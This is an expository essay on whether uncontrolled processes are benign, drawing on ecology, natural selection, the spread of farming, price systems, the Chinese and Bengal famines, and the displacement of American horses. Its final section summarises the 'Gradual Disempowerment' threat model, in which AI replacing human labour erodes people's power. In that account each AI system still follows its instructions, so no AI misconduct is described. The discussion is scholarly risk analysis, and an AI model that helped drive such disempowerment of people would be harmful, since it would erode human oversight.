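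In 1972 Robert May, a physicist who had turned to ecology, reached the opposite conclusion from a simple model. Take *S* species whose numbers are in balance. Each one, left to itself, would recover from a disturbance at a rate of 1. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, and the strength of the effect is a random number with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ. When *S* is large, the whole system almost certainly recovers from a small disturbance if

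σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly doesn't if σ√(*SC*) is greater than 1.

*SC* is roughly the number of other species that affect each one. Their random pushes partly cancel, so the combined push grows with the square root of their number, while each species' own tendency to recover stays at 1. If σ is 0.25 and a fifth of the possible links exist, the limit is 80 species. The ecologist Stefano Allesina points out that this is hard to reconcile with nature, where many species live together in complex webs.

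Part of the answer is that real webs are not random. May noted that 12 species with links scattered at random had almost no chance of being stable, while the same number of links gathered into three separate groups of four species gave a 35% chance. Allesina and Tang (2012) worked out separate stability conditions for different kinds of relationship. Predator–prey relationships tend to stabilise a system through the kind of feedback that links foxes and rabbits. A web of them can be any size and still be stable, provided the pairs are tightly coupled. Competition tends to destabilise a system, because when one competitor gains, its rival declines and leaves it room to gain more. Mutual help also tends to destabilise, because when one partner declines, it can make the other decline too. But Allesina and Tang also found that giving predator–prey webs a realistic structure, or a large majority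 of weak links, made them less likely to be stable.

Whether an ecosystem is stable depends on how its parts connect, and May's kind of stability covers only small disturbances. A big one can push an ecosystem into a different state that then maintains itself, which ecologists call a regime shift. This seems to be happening in the Jemez Mountains. After a severe fire kills every tree over a wide area, seeds from the surviving conifers can't reach the middle. Shrubs resprout and crowd out seedlings, and later fires burn the same ground again, which keeps it as shrubland. Wion and colleagues expect such places to stay treeless for decades to centuries, or longer.

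The cod fishery off Newfoundland collapsed faster. Europeans had fished there for nearly five centuries when factory trawlers pushed the annual catch to about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977 Canada took charge of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and set quotas that it expected would let the cod recover. But its scientists overestimated how many cod were left, partly because they relied on the trawlers' catch rates. These stayed high as the population fell, because the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals that the crews were good at finding. Cold water and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat, probably made the decline worse. By 1992, when the government closed the fishery for a planned two years, only a few per cent of the spawning stock of the early 1960s remained. The closure put around 30,000 people out of work and lasted until 2024.

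The history of the cod does not clearly support either side of the argument. Fleets overfished the cod when almost no one controlled the fishery, but the stock collapsed while Canada had the authority to set catches. Canada could not correct its quotas in time because it lacked an accurate measurement of how the catches were affecting the fish.

### Why people fitted ecosystems that nobody designed for them

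Ecosystems don't return to conditions that are good for people in the way that a thermostat returns a room to a set temperature. The feedback between foxes and rabbits would work just as well at numbers too low to feed a hunter. After the cod off Newfoundland were gone, shrimp and snow crab became abundant, and nothing in the sea tended to restore the fish that the towns there depended on.

People fit their ecosystems in large part because they and their ancestors adapted to them. Over two billion years ago, microbes began filling the air with oxygen, a waste product that was probably poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. People can breathe it because they descend from organisms that adapted to it. On shorter timescales, people adapted by changing what they ate or by leaving. The Sahara had lakes and grassland until roughly five thousand years ago, and when the rains failed, herders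 left, many of them moving towards the Nile.

Moving and switching foods are ways to control exposure, but they require somewhere to go and something else to eat. Newfoundlanders had both. Some crews turned to crab and shrimp, the government paid income support, and the province lost about a tenth of its population over the next decade, mostly to other parts of Canada. Chinese villagers in 1960 had much less choice. The household registration system restricted where they could live, and central planners decided most of what they planted. Sweet potatoes would have helped, since they grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, but the government did not let farmers grow them for their own use until after 1960, when the deadliest year of the famine was over.

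## Natural selection and the spread of farming

People can live in many ecosystems because natural selection adapted their ancestors to them. Nobody directed natural selection, yet it produced hands, eyes, brains and immune systems. This looks like strong evidence that lack of control need not be catastrophic, but selection worked largely through early death, and for most of history about half of all children died before they grew up. Similar competition between societies later spread farming over most of the world, although many early farmers seem to have been less healthy than the hunter-gatherers they displaced.

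### A process that keeps whatever spreads

Natural selection happens wherever organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variation, and some variants leave more offspring than others. In the simplest model, carriers of a variant leave 1 + *s* offspring for every one that non-carriers leave. If *r* is the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, then after one generation

*r*(next) = (1 + *s*) × *r*

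A variant with a 1% advantage takes about 1,400 generations to spread from one individual in a thousand to 999 in a thousand. That is nearly 40,000 years for people and about a month for bacteria that divide every half hour.

The equation has no term for whether the variant makes its carriers' lives better. Variants that spread often do, because healthy animals tend to leave more offspring, but there are many exceptions. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against severe malaria, so the gene became common in malarial regions. But each child of two carriers has a one in four chance of inheriting two copies, which cause a disease that usually kills in childhood without treatment. Some house mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it. A male with one copy passes it to 90% or more of his offspring instead of the usual half, so it persists even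 though two copies often kill a mouse before birth or leave a male sterile.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the same gap between fitness and value with an imaginary plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but that would not make the outcome good.

### Half of all children

*Infant and child death in the human environment of evolutionary adaptation* (Volk and Atkinson, 2013) collected death rates from 20 hunter-gatherer populations and 43 historical ones. It estimated that about 27% of infants died in their first year and 47.5% of children died before puberty. The rates hardly differed between the hunter-gatherer and historical populations. For the hunter-gatherers alone, Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) gives averages of 26.8% and 48.8%.

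These figures have some weaknesses. Only one of the hunter-gatherer studies concerns ancient people, at the Indian Knoll site in Kentucky around 2500 BCE, where an estimated 56% died before puberty. The rest describe recent foragers, who often live on poor land and trade with their neighbours. Volk and Atkinson excluded groups if modern food, medicine or sanitation had significantly affected their death rates, but the remaining groups may still differ from Stone Age ones. The historical rates are probably too low, because many communities kept no record of infants who died soon after birth, and small bones decay quickly.

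Population growth provides a separate check on child mortality, which must have been high because birth rates were high and the population grew slowly. If couples have *b* children on average, and a share *q* of those children become parents, the population multiplies by *bq*/2 each generation. Our World in Data puts growth from 10,000 BCE to 1700 at 0.04% a year, or about 1% a generation, so *bq*/2 must have been close to 1.01. If couples had four children, about half of the children died young or never became parents, and if couples had six, about two thirds did.

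In 1950, a quarter of the world's children died before 15, compared with about 4% today. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that mortality among children under five has fallen 60% since 1990. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Child mortality (under 5 years)* (2026), attributes the decline to wider immunisation, better nutrition and treatment, and more skilled help at births. These measures also weaken selection, because a child with little natural resistance to measles, for example, can survive if vaccination keeps the virus away from her.

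Humans have lived under natural selection for some 300,000 years, but most of the improvement in children's chances of survival came in the last two hundred. Many foragers who reached adulthood may have lived well, but any account on which humanity "flourished" under natural selection has to include the parents who lost half their children. Survival improved as people gained more control over their exposure to disease and hunger, and that control remains very unequal. UNICEF reports that under-five mortality is 57 times higher in the worst-off country than in the best-off one. Infections cause 54% of under-five deaths in sub-Saharan Africa but 9% in Europe and Northern America. Progress has also slowed. The global under-five mortality rate has fallen by 1.5% a year since 2015, compared with 3.9% a year from 2000 to 2015.

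### How bacteria defeat drugs without trying to

Vaccines and sewers have kept working for generations, but antibiotics have not lasted as well. A large population of bacteria often includes a few cells that can survive a particular drug. The drug kills the others, and the survivors multiply. Many bacteria can also pass resistance genes directly to nearby bacteria, sometimes of other species.

Bacteria can become resistant to a drug without detecting it, because the mutations that protect them can arise before they are exposed. Joshua and Esther Lederberg showed this in 1952. They pressed velvet onto bacterial colonies growing on a plate, then used it to stamp the same pattern of cells onto plates containing the antibiotic streptomycin. Resistant colonies appeared in the same places on each new plate. When the Lederbergs took cells from those places on the original plate, which had never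 contained streptomycin, they found resistant bacteria there too.

Antibiotic resistance is a clear case of counter-adaptation, and it can develop quickly. At one London hospital, the share of *Staphylococcus aureus* samples resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Chemists then developed methicillin, which the bacteria's penicillin-destroying enzyme could not easily break down. Doctors began using it around 1960, and a British laboratory reported resistant strains in 1961.

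In 2024, the international project Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance published estimates in *The Lancet* of deaths from bacterial resistance. It estimated that 1.14 million people died in 2021 who would have survived if their infections had responded to drugs. A broader count, which includes every death in which a resistant infection played a part, was 4.71 million. The project's main projection is that these figures will reach 1.91 million and 8.22 million in 2050. The numbers rely heavily on modelling because hospitals in many poor countries seldom test for resistance. The project also estimated that between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half among children under five but rose by more than 80% among people over 70. Preventing infections has helped children even as the drugs have become less reliable.

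Bacteria are therefore weaker evidence than storms that lack of control need not be catastrophic, because antibiotics become less effective with use and people have to keep finding new ones. Natural selection can produce resistance without aiming at it, but its inability to plan ahead limits how well it can do so. Suppose one cell in a hundred million resists one drug, one in a hundred million resists another, and the two mutations are independent. Only one cell in ten quadrillion would resist both, and no patient carries nearly that many cells. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. Resistance to vaccines is much rarer than resistance to drugs, and smallpox disappeared without evolving a way around its vaccine. In 2017 the biologists David Kennedy and Andrew Read suggested that this is because vaccines usually act before a germ has multiplied inside the patient,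 and because the immune response they produce targets many parts of the germ at once.

### How farming replaced foraging

Selection can act on societies as well as organisms. A practice spreads if the societies that adopt it grow faster, conquer their neighbours or attract imitators, even if their members would have been better off without it. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi explains the spread of farming this way. Farming produces more food than foraging on the same land, so farming societies grew larger. They fought foragers for territory and tended to win. Over thousands of years, foragers had to leave, take up farming or die, until nearly everyone farmed.

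People made many decisions, such as which seeds to sow and which woods to clear, but nobody could decide whether humanity as a whole would farm. Stone Age people had no way to reach or enforce an agreement across continents. A band that refused to farm could still lose its land to neighbours who farmed, and a village that regretted farming might already have too many people to live on wild food. Farming also spread very slowly. Archaeologists estimate that it crossed Europe at about a kilometre a year, so a person who lived fifty years might have seen it advance by two days' walk.

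Assadi quotes Jared Diamond's description of farming as "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but objects that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it. He presents competition as a plausible reading of the genetic evidence, so foragers in some places may have taken up farming willingly. But that would not mean that anyone chose the overall result.

### What the skeletons show

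According to Assadi, early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers. The evidence comes mainly from bones and teeth. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, people took up intensive maize farming around 1150 CE. Compared with the foragers before them, the farmers had nearly 50% more enamel defects, a sign of hunger or illness in childhood. A bone condition linked to anaemia was four times as common among the farmers, and bone lesions from infection were three times as common.

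Height is another measure, because children who are often hungry or ill grow less. But height also depends on genes, and Europe's first farmers were mostly descended from Anatolian migrants, so they might have differed in height from local foragers whatever they ate. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by comparing the skeletal heights of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights predicted from their DNA. Relative to the predictions, people of the Neolithic, when farming arrived, were on average 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. By the Iron Age people had gained back 3.3 cm.

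This result is less certain than it looks. When Marciniak and colleagues also adjusted for differences in overall ancestry, the gap between foragers and early farmers shrank to 2.8 cm and could have been due to chance. The genetic predictions are also based on studies of living people and may be less accurate for people who died thousands of years ago.

A more general objection applies to most of the skeletal evidence. In 1992 James Wood and colleagues pointed out that bone lesions take time to form, so a skeleton with lesions may belong to someone who survived an illness for years, and one without them to someone the same illness killed in a week. They also noted that the average age at death in a cemetery depends on births as well as deaths. A growing population has a larger share of children, so a larger share of its dead are children, even if the risk of death at each age stays the same.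 At Dickson Mounds, estimated life expectancy fell from 26 years to 19 after the change to farming, but some of the drop may reflect a higher birth rate.

Other evidence suggests that farming did less harm, or none. *Human uniqueness?*, a comparison of small-scale societies with chimpanzees, reports lower average death rates among non-foragers than among hunter-gatherers at nearly every age. But these recent societies may not resemble the first farming villages. Volk and Atkinson's rates suggest that farming made little difference to a child's chance of reaching adulthood. Farming probably made people shorter and sicker in many places, though how much is still uncertain. The evidence does not clearly show that it made children more likely to die.

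Farming greatly increased the number of people, whatever it did to their health. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* cites an estimate that population grew by 0.001 to 0.003% a year in the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago. The later rate of 0.04% a year is still tiny, but over 11,700 years it multiplies a population about a hundredfold. If half of all children become parents, a rise from 4 births per couple to about 4.04 is enough to produce that growth. A practice that leads to one extra birth for every 25 couples can therefore spread across most of the world, even if it makes those couples' lives somewhat worse.

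### The gains from industrialisation

Nobody chose industrialisation either. British manufacturers installed steam engines to cut their costs, competitors had to follow, and governments elsewhere promoted industry partly because they feared countries that had already industrialised. Yet this change has gone far better for most people. Cold Takes' *Was life better in hunter gatherer times* estimates that before farming more than 35% of children died by the age of ten, compared with under 1% in today's high-income countries, and that people were very short by today's standards. Foragers may have been healthier than early farmers, but they were much worse off than people in rich countries are now.

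Industrialisation is the best historical example for the reply, but it did not improve health automatically. In the 1840s life expectancy at birth was under 30 years in Liverpool, compared with about 40 in England as a whole. Industry made Britain richer, but councils had to decide to build sewers and pipe in clean water. Historians disagree about how much of the later fall in deaths came from such measures and how much from better food. In either case, people used their new wealth to control their exposure to disease.

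Whether farming seems worth it also depends on when someone judges it. An observer in 1700 could have looked back on some ten thousand years of farming and found no society with a large and lasting fall in child mortality. Even if farming was worth it because it eventually led to industry, hundreds of generations of farmers died before that benefit arrived.

### When humanity could choose its future

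Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future could still be good, since the definition concerns only how it comes about. The definition also excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections or a regulated market.

He describes three conditions under which humanity might avoid an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that people do not want but that give an advantage to whoever adopts them. Without one, strong coordination between independent groups might achieve the same. In the 1970s, for example, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved on by one spot every day, and the fishers enforced the system themselves. Alternatively, defence might become so much easier than attack that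 a group could ignore its competitors. Some foragers on remote islands, perhaps including those on the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, were in this position until farming peoples had ships that could reach them.

If competition always wins when all three are missing, a person's estimates give a minimum probability for an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

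Assadi does not give numbers. Someone who put the three probabilities at 60%, 70% and 70% would get at least a 29% chance of an evolutionary future. Putting each at 20% would bring the minimum below 1%, but that means being 80% confident at every step that the condition will be met. Assadi argues that anyone who dismisses an evolutionary future needs very confident beliefs about politics and technology.

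The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that competition otherwise always wins. Assadi gives current counterexamples. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, which he thinks puts them at an economic disadvantage, and old constitutions and religions survive without obviously being the most competitive. He replies that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. Technology has been changing too fast for any set of institutions to displace the others, and people are rich enough to afford some inefficiency. If technology stopped improving and incomes fell back towards subsistence, competition could again determine how people live.

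Assadi also thinks technology could make deliberate choice easier, for instance if AI systems with stable goals enforced rules over very long periods. But he is cautious about pursuing any of this, because a world government might turn into a permanent tyranny with no outside country to compare it with.

### Prosperity and small families

Bostrom has a more specific reason to think that present prosperity might not last. Average income rises only when the economy grows faster than the population. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that incomes could not keep rising for long, because people with more food would have more surviving children until incomes fell again. The last two centuries seem to refute him. Bostrom explains this by noting that people have far fewer children than they could support, and that human reproduction is slow in any case.

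He calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium. Human inclinations evolved in an environment that no longer exists, and selection has not yet adapted them to the current one. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to as many sperm banks as he could, but few men want to. People evolved a desire for sex and an attachment to their children, which used to produce large families. With contraception, they can satisfy both with only one or two children.

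Bostrom gives the Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that rejects birth control, as an example of a group with very large families. A 1953 study found that Hutterite women had nine children on average. If all nine became parents, the population would grow 4.5-fold in a generation, or by 5 to 6% a year. The world economy usually grows more slowly than that, so incomes would fall if everyone lived this way.

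Bostrom thinks that if technology and society stopped changing, evolution would probably produce people who wanted more children or disliked contraception, and that culture might have the same effect sooner. So far, however, births per woman worldwide have fallen from about five in the 1960s to little more than two. Children also often abandon their parents' customs, which slows the spread of any tradition of large families. So the disequilibrium could last a long time, although Bostrom notes that digital minds able to copy themselves could end it very quickly.

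Bostrom's argument weakens evolution as a precedent for the reply, because it implies that people are prosperous partly because they are not doing what selection favors. He concludes that if evolution would otherwise lead somewhere terrible, only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could redirect it. A country that taxed the most competitive ways of life to protect better ones would be outcompeted by countries that didn't. This requirement is close to Assadi's three conditions, since Bostrom would count a permanent alliance that could enforce its basic laws as a singleton. The main difference is that Assadi also allows for groups that are safe enough to ignore everyone else.

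### Values that nobody chose

Competition can also change what people value, and Robin Hanson expects values to keep changing in ways nobody chose, even without AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, which Arjun Panickssery (2023) excerpted, Hanson considers the fear that endless change will take civilisation somewhere people do not want to go. He writes that people have benefited from change overall, "but maybe we just got lucky". He says those who find the risk too great could try to stop change altogether, or create central powers strong enough to allow only changes most people approve of. He thinks this may be worth considering, but that AI "isn't the fundamental problem".

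Hanson gives a reason not to single out AI, but Joe Carlsmith replies in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* that the same reason could make someone more worried about the future in general. Suppose that even without AI, human values would drift until the future was worthless by the standards of people alive now. Carlsmith argues that anyone who cares about the future should then conclude that people need more control over how values change, not that they should worry less about AI.

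Hanson also relies on the idea that people today are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad of the process that gave them their own values. Even beings who wanted to create as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after careful reflection, would be glad they had not controlled the future more, and perhaps they would. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments could have changed his mind, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

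Hanson cannot give that answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. If he is right, and the Greeks would still be horrified after reflection, their example gives people today no reason to accept whatever values come next. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified the Greeks, or hunter-gatherers, would be. That criticism seems fair, though nobody can confirm it by asking them.

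Carlsmith's argument shows that unchosen change can be bad, but not that anyone could safely control it. He admits some discomfort with one generation trying to shape the values of the next. He thinks influencing which kinds of people come to exist is different from brainwashing people who already exist. He would also leave room for moral changes that people today would accept if they thought them through.

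## Prices: coordination without a planner, and whom it leaves out

Markets run on competition, as the spread of farming did. But they are better evidence for the reply that we were never in control, because economists can explain why an economy often works better when nobody runs all of it. Bakers set their own prices, but nobody coordinates the prices of bread, coal, rent and labour across a country.

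### A shortage of tin

The best-known explanation comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. No one person knows what everybody wants, what materials exist and every way of using them. If someone did, finding the best plan would be a problem in logic. Instead, a shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty, and a factory manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily, and they disappear when officials combine them into statistics. A planning office might know the national stock of roof tiles without knowing that one factory's roof began to leak this morning.

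Hayek's main example is tin. If a mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A cannery owner who has never heard of the mine now has a reason to use thinner plate or switch to glass jars. If enough canneries switch, glass becomes more expensive too, and people who use glass have a reason to save some. Tens of thousands of people use less tin, though hardly any of them know why and nobody has ordered them to. Hayek called this a "marvel", and said he chose the word to shock readers who took the price system for granted.

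He did not think the adjustment was perfect, and he noted that it works less well when prices are rigid. He also thought people had stumbled on the price system without understanding it and still had a lot to learn about using it.

The reply requires only that people can do well without overall control. Hayek makes the stronger claim that a central controller would usually do worse. But his economy contains a lot of small-scale control, since he describes competition as planning by many separate people. The cannery owner watches the price of tin, changes her product, and checks her accounts to see whether the change worked. This is a complete control loop in the sense Chin and colleagues describe. Markets are therefore good evidence that nobody needs to direct the whole economy, but much weaker evidence that people would do well after handing the small decisions to AI too.

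### Grain quotas in China

Between 1959 and 1961 China had the deadliest famine on record. Officials set quotas for grain and had banned private trade in it. The campaign against sparrows probably reduced harvests, but smaller harvests don't fully explain why so many people starved.

In *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) compared the grain left in the countryside with what people there needed. The 19 provinces they studied held 77% of the population and had about 87% of the famine deaths. After the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the rural population still had about 2,330 calories per person per day. Meng and colleagues estimate that people of all ages needed an average of 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy growth, and 804 to stay alive. To push the average below 804, the state would have had to take 73% of the harvest,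 several times the recorded share.

The calculation relies on official harvest figures, which statisticians corrected after Mao's death, and on a rough estimate of the minimum food a person needs to survive. But the margin is so large that moderate errors would not remove it. If there was enough food on average, some places must have had far less than others.

In normal years, a province's death rate was not clearly related to how much grain it grew per person. During the famine, surprisingly, more people died where the land produced more. Mortality rose about half a standard deviation more in a province that was one standard deviation more productive.

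Local officials exaggerated their harvests during the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of forced collectivisation and industrialisation that began in 1958, so false reports could have created this pattern. Meng and colleagues therefore estimated each province's output from its weather, soil, land area and rural population, using the relationship between these and harvests in other years. For 511 counties, they also used the 1990 census to count how many people born in each year were still alive. Famine kills infants and prevents births, so it leaves a small generation. The generation born during the famine was smallest in the counties with the best growing conditions.

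They blame the way the state collected grain. Officials aimed to take everything a region grew beyond what its people needed for food and seed, so productive regions gave up a larger share. Officials set the quotas in advance, and because verifying a harvest often took more than a year, in practice they based the quotas on harvests from two or more years earlier.

Suppose two regions have equal populations and each needs 100 units of grain. Officials expect the first to grow 200 and the second to grow 120, so they set quotas of 100 and 20. Both harvests then fall 15% short, which is about how far China's output per person fell in 1959. The first region grows 170 and keeps 70, while the second grows 102 and keeps 82. The more productive region goes hungrier because it loses 30 units rather than 18, and with fixed quotas the whole loss comes out of what the villagers eat. If officials had known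 the true harvests in time, they could have taken 70 and 2, leaving each region with the 100 it needed.

Meng and colleagues estimate, in what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that this mechanism explains 32 to 43% of the famine deaths. Other causes could account for the rest. Provincial leaders' zeal may be one, but leaders in the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous, so zeal cannot explain why those provinces suffered more.

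A 2010 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, recommended an earlier version of the research as "a very good applied study of Mises and Hayek" (Ludwig von Mises was an earlier critic of central planning). That is partly right, because the slow checking of harvests is the kind of problem Hayek described. But the leaders also ignored news that did reach them. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, warned of famine at a meeting in July 1959, and they did not reduce that year's quotas. The state had also banned private stores of grain and stopped villagers from leaving, so they could not protect themselves from a bad harvest in the usual ways. Yet central control also helped to end the famine, when the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside in 1961 and began importing more grain than it exported.

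The research also does not show that a free market would have saved everyone. Rising prices in the hungriest counties would have given traders a reason to bring grain in, but only if the villagers had something to pay with.

### Bengal in 1943

In *Poverty and Famines*, the economist Amartya Sen (1981) put the ability to pay at the centre of his theory of famine. He defined a person's entitlement as the food and other goods she can get through work, ownership, trade or public support. A farmer can eat his own crop, a fisherman can trade his catch for rice, and a labourer can buy rice with her wages. Any of these ways of getting food can fail while there is still plenty of food in the market.

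Sen's best-known case is the 1943 famine in Bengal, then a province of British India. The official inquiry estimated that 1.5 million people died. Sen put the number at about three million, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna later estimated 2.1 million.

Japan conquered Burma in 1942, which cut off a small but regular supply of rice. The authorities gave priority to Calcutta, where up to a million workers produced supplies for the war. They also removed rice from coastal districts and seized or destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people, so that an invading army could not use them. Many fishermen and boatmen lost their livelihoods as a result. The price of rice in Calcutta rose from 10 to 20 rupees a maund (about 37 kg) between November 1942 and the following spring. By late 1943 it had reached 80 rupees in parts of eastern Bengal, and rural wages lagged far behind.

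By Sen's figures, Bengal had about 9% more food per person in the famine year of 1943 than in 1941, a year without famine. He argued that wartime spending raised some people's incomes and drove up prices, while speculators kept rice off the market, until labourers could no longer afford to eat.

The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, thinks Bengal's food shortage was real. Even a normal harvest of 9 million tons provided less than 2,000 calories a day for an adult man, so Bengal had little to spare. A fungus had damaged the main rice crop, and official forecasts imply that the crop fell by more than half in several western districts. In February 1943 a provincial minister announced a harvest of 6.9 million tons against a requirement of 9.3 million, a gap of about a quarter, while a leading merchant estimated that Bengal was only a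 million tons short. Ó Gráda doesn't think anyone can now settle the size of the shortfall.

His evidence against large-scale hoarding is more convincing than the harvest figures. In June 1943 the provincial government sent committees with 30,000 temporary workers to look for hidden rice in the countryside. In August, 2,850 officers searched 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The searchers recorded about 300,000 tons in the districts, nearly all of it ordinary stock, and enough in Calcutta to feed the city for about a month. If speculators had held huge hoards, prices should also have fallen further in early 1944, when a good new crop would have pushed them to sell.

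Ó Gráda concludes that Bengal could have coped with the shortfall in peacetime. He mainly blames the war cabinet in London for refusing to divert enough ships to carry grain to Bengal.

This damages Sen's claim about speculators more than his general theory. Harvests fell most in the west of the province, but nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths occurred in the east. When Ó Gráda compared districts, the fall in output did not predict the rise in deaths, and he accepts that this supports an entitlement explanation.

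Government restrictions also kept prices from working as Hayek described. In June 1943 rice cost about 30 rupees a maund in one Bengal market and about 6 in Sind, on the other side of India. Normally, a trader could have made a large profit by moving rice between them. But other provinces restricted exports, and Bengal received only 44,000 tons in seven months under a plan to send it 370,000 tons in a year. More trade would probably have lowered prices in Bengal, but it would have helped the poorest only if prices had fallen to what they could pay.

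### A hundred sacks of rice

An example shows how people can starve without any fall in the food supply. A district has 100 sacks of rice, 50 town households and 50 labouring households. Each town household has an income of 30 and each labouring household has an income of 10. They all spend everything on rice. The price that sells every sack is total income divided by 100.

| | Price of a sack | Sacks per town household | Sacks per labouring household |
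|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Town incomes double to 60 | 35 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| Labourers then lose their incomes | 30 | 2 | 0 |

In the second row, the labourers earn as much as before and the harvest is the same, but they get 43% less rice because the townspeople can outbid them. In the third row, the labourers get no rice, yet the market still clears, meaning that every sack finds a buyer at the going price. The outcome is also efficient in the usual economic sense, because nobody could have more rice without someone else having less.

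When the labourers lose their incomes, the price of rice also falls, from 35 to 30. A merchant in the next province who watched only the price would conclude that the district needed rice less urgently than before. Hayek's cannery owner can rely on the price of tin because other buyers have money to bid for it, but hunger affects the price of rice only if hungry people have money to spend.

The same arithmetic suggests that Sen and his critics could both be partly right. If incomes stay at their starting levels and the harvest falls by a fifth, the labourers get 0.4 sacks each. If town incomes also double, the labourers get 0.23. The example exaggerates the effect of higher town incomes, since people who become richer don't spend all the extra money on rice. It also leaves out the rice that high prices would normally attract from elsewhere, though in Bengal the export restrictions kept much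 of that rice away.

Most people in market economies have done much better than the labourers in the example, mainly because somebody wanted to buy their labour. They also had protections outside the market. Laws made employers pay what they owed and stopped stronger neighbours from taking a family's land. Public relief could feed people when their wages failed. India's colonial Famine Codes provided for rations, but Bengal's food minister could not apply them in 1943 because he had too little grain.

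Votes and a free press put pressure on governments to provide relief. Sen argued that famines are unlikely in democracies for this reason. Ó Gráda cites research finding that Indian states with wider newspaper circulation and stronger electoral accountability gave more generous help. In Bengal, wartime censors limited what newspapers could print. The Calcutta *Statesman* published its photographs of the famine in August 1943, after starvation had become widespread.

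### American horses

A labourer in Bengal could still work, although her wages bought too little, whereas the work of horses in the United States lost almost all its economic value. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Over the same period, farm tractors increased from about 25,000 to 4.7 million, and registered cars from 2.3 million to more than 60 million.

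A horse eats even when there is no work for it, and before tractors roughly a quarter of American cropland grew feed for horses and mules. Once a tractor could do the same work for less, farmers bred fewer horses and sent many of the old ones to slaughter. The farmers had nothing against horses, and nobody planned the overall decline. Earlier machines had not had this effect. Railways even increased demand for horses, because goods still had to get to and from stations.

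The comparison with people has limits. Horses owned nothing, could not vote or go to court, and had no way to learn a new trade. Their owners also decided how many would be born. Several million horses live in the United States today, mostly because people enjoy riding and keeping them, so usefulness was not their only protection. But usefulness had kept their numbers so high until something cheaper came along.

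### When economies and states need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their usefulness too, and much of their power with it. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as economies, states and cultures come to need people less, without any sudden takeover. Every AI system could follow its instructions faithfully while this happened. The argument makes six claims:

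1. **Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.** Kulveit and colleagues do not claim that these systems are just, and they point out that states have seized property and committed genocide.
2. **Two things keep the systems working for people.** One is deliberate influence, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is dependence on human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of national output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, so the economy consists largely of people producing things for other people. States depend on people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
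3. **Both weaken if AI replaces people.** A strike has little force when the employer can run the business without the strikers. Households that lose their wages have less to spend, so firms have less reason to make what they want. A government with automated weapons no longer needs soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.
4. **AI could follow harmful incentives more effectively.** Media companies, for example, already profit from material that people find hard to put down, and AI could find such material much faster. An ideology that ruins its followers has usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it without human believers.
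5. **Problems in one system spread to the others.** Tobacco companies used their profits to influence both governments and public attitudes. Attempts to fix one system can also put more strain on another. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them from taxes on AI companies, they depend on the state more just as it depends on them less.
6. **If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose the ability to command resources or influence events.** In the end, they might be unable to feed themselves.

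Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in a far larger economy. In the absolute kind, people can't afford land, energy or food. Either could be a catastrophe if it were worldwide and lasting.

According to this argument, nobody has ever controlled the economy as a whole, but it has produced good results partly because people have been useful, which advanced AI might change. If so, the history of markets offers little reassurance about an economy that runs without human workers.

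The hardest part to test is how much dependence matters. Kulveit and colleagues say its importance is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. Their closest examples are rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But political scientists disagree about how strong this effect is. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found that oil income did not generally make them less democratic. In 2014 Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that it had made countries less democratic since about 1980, after many governments took control of their oil industries. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one.

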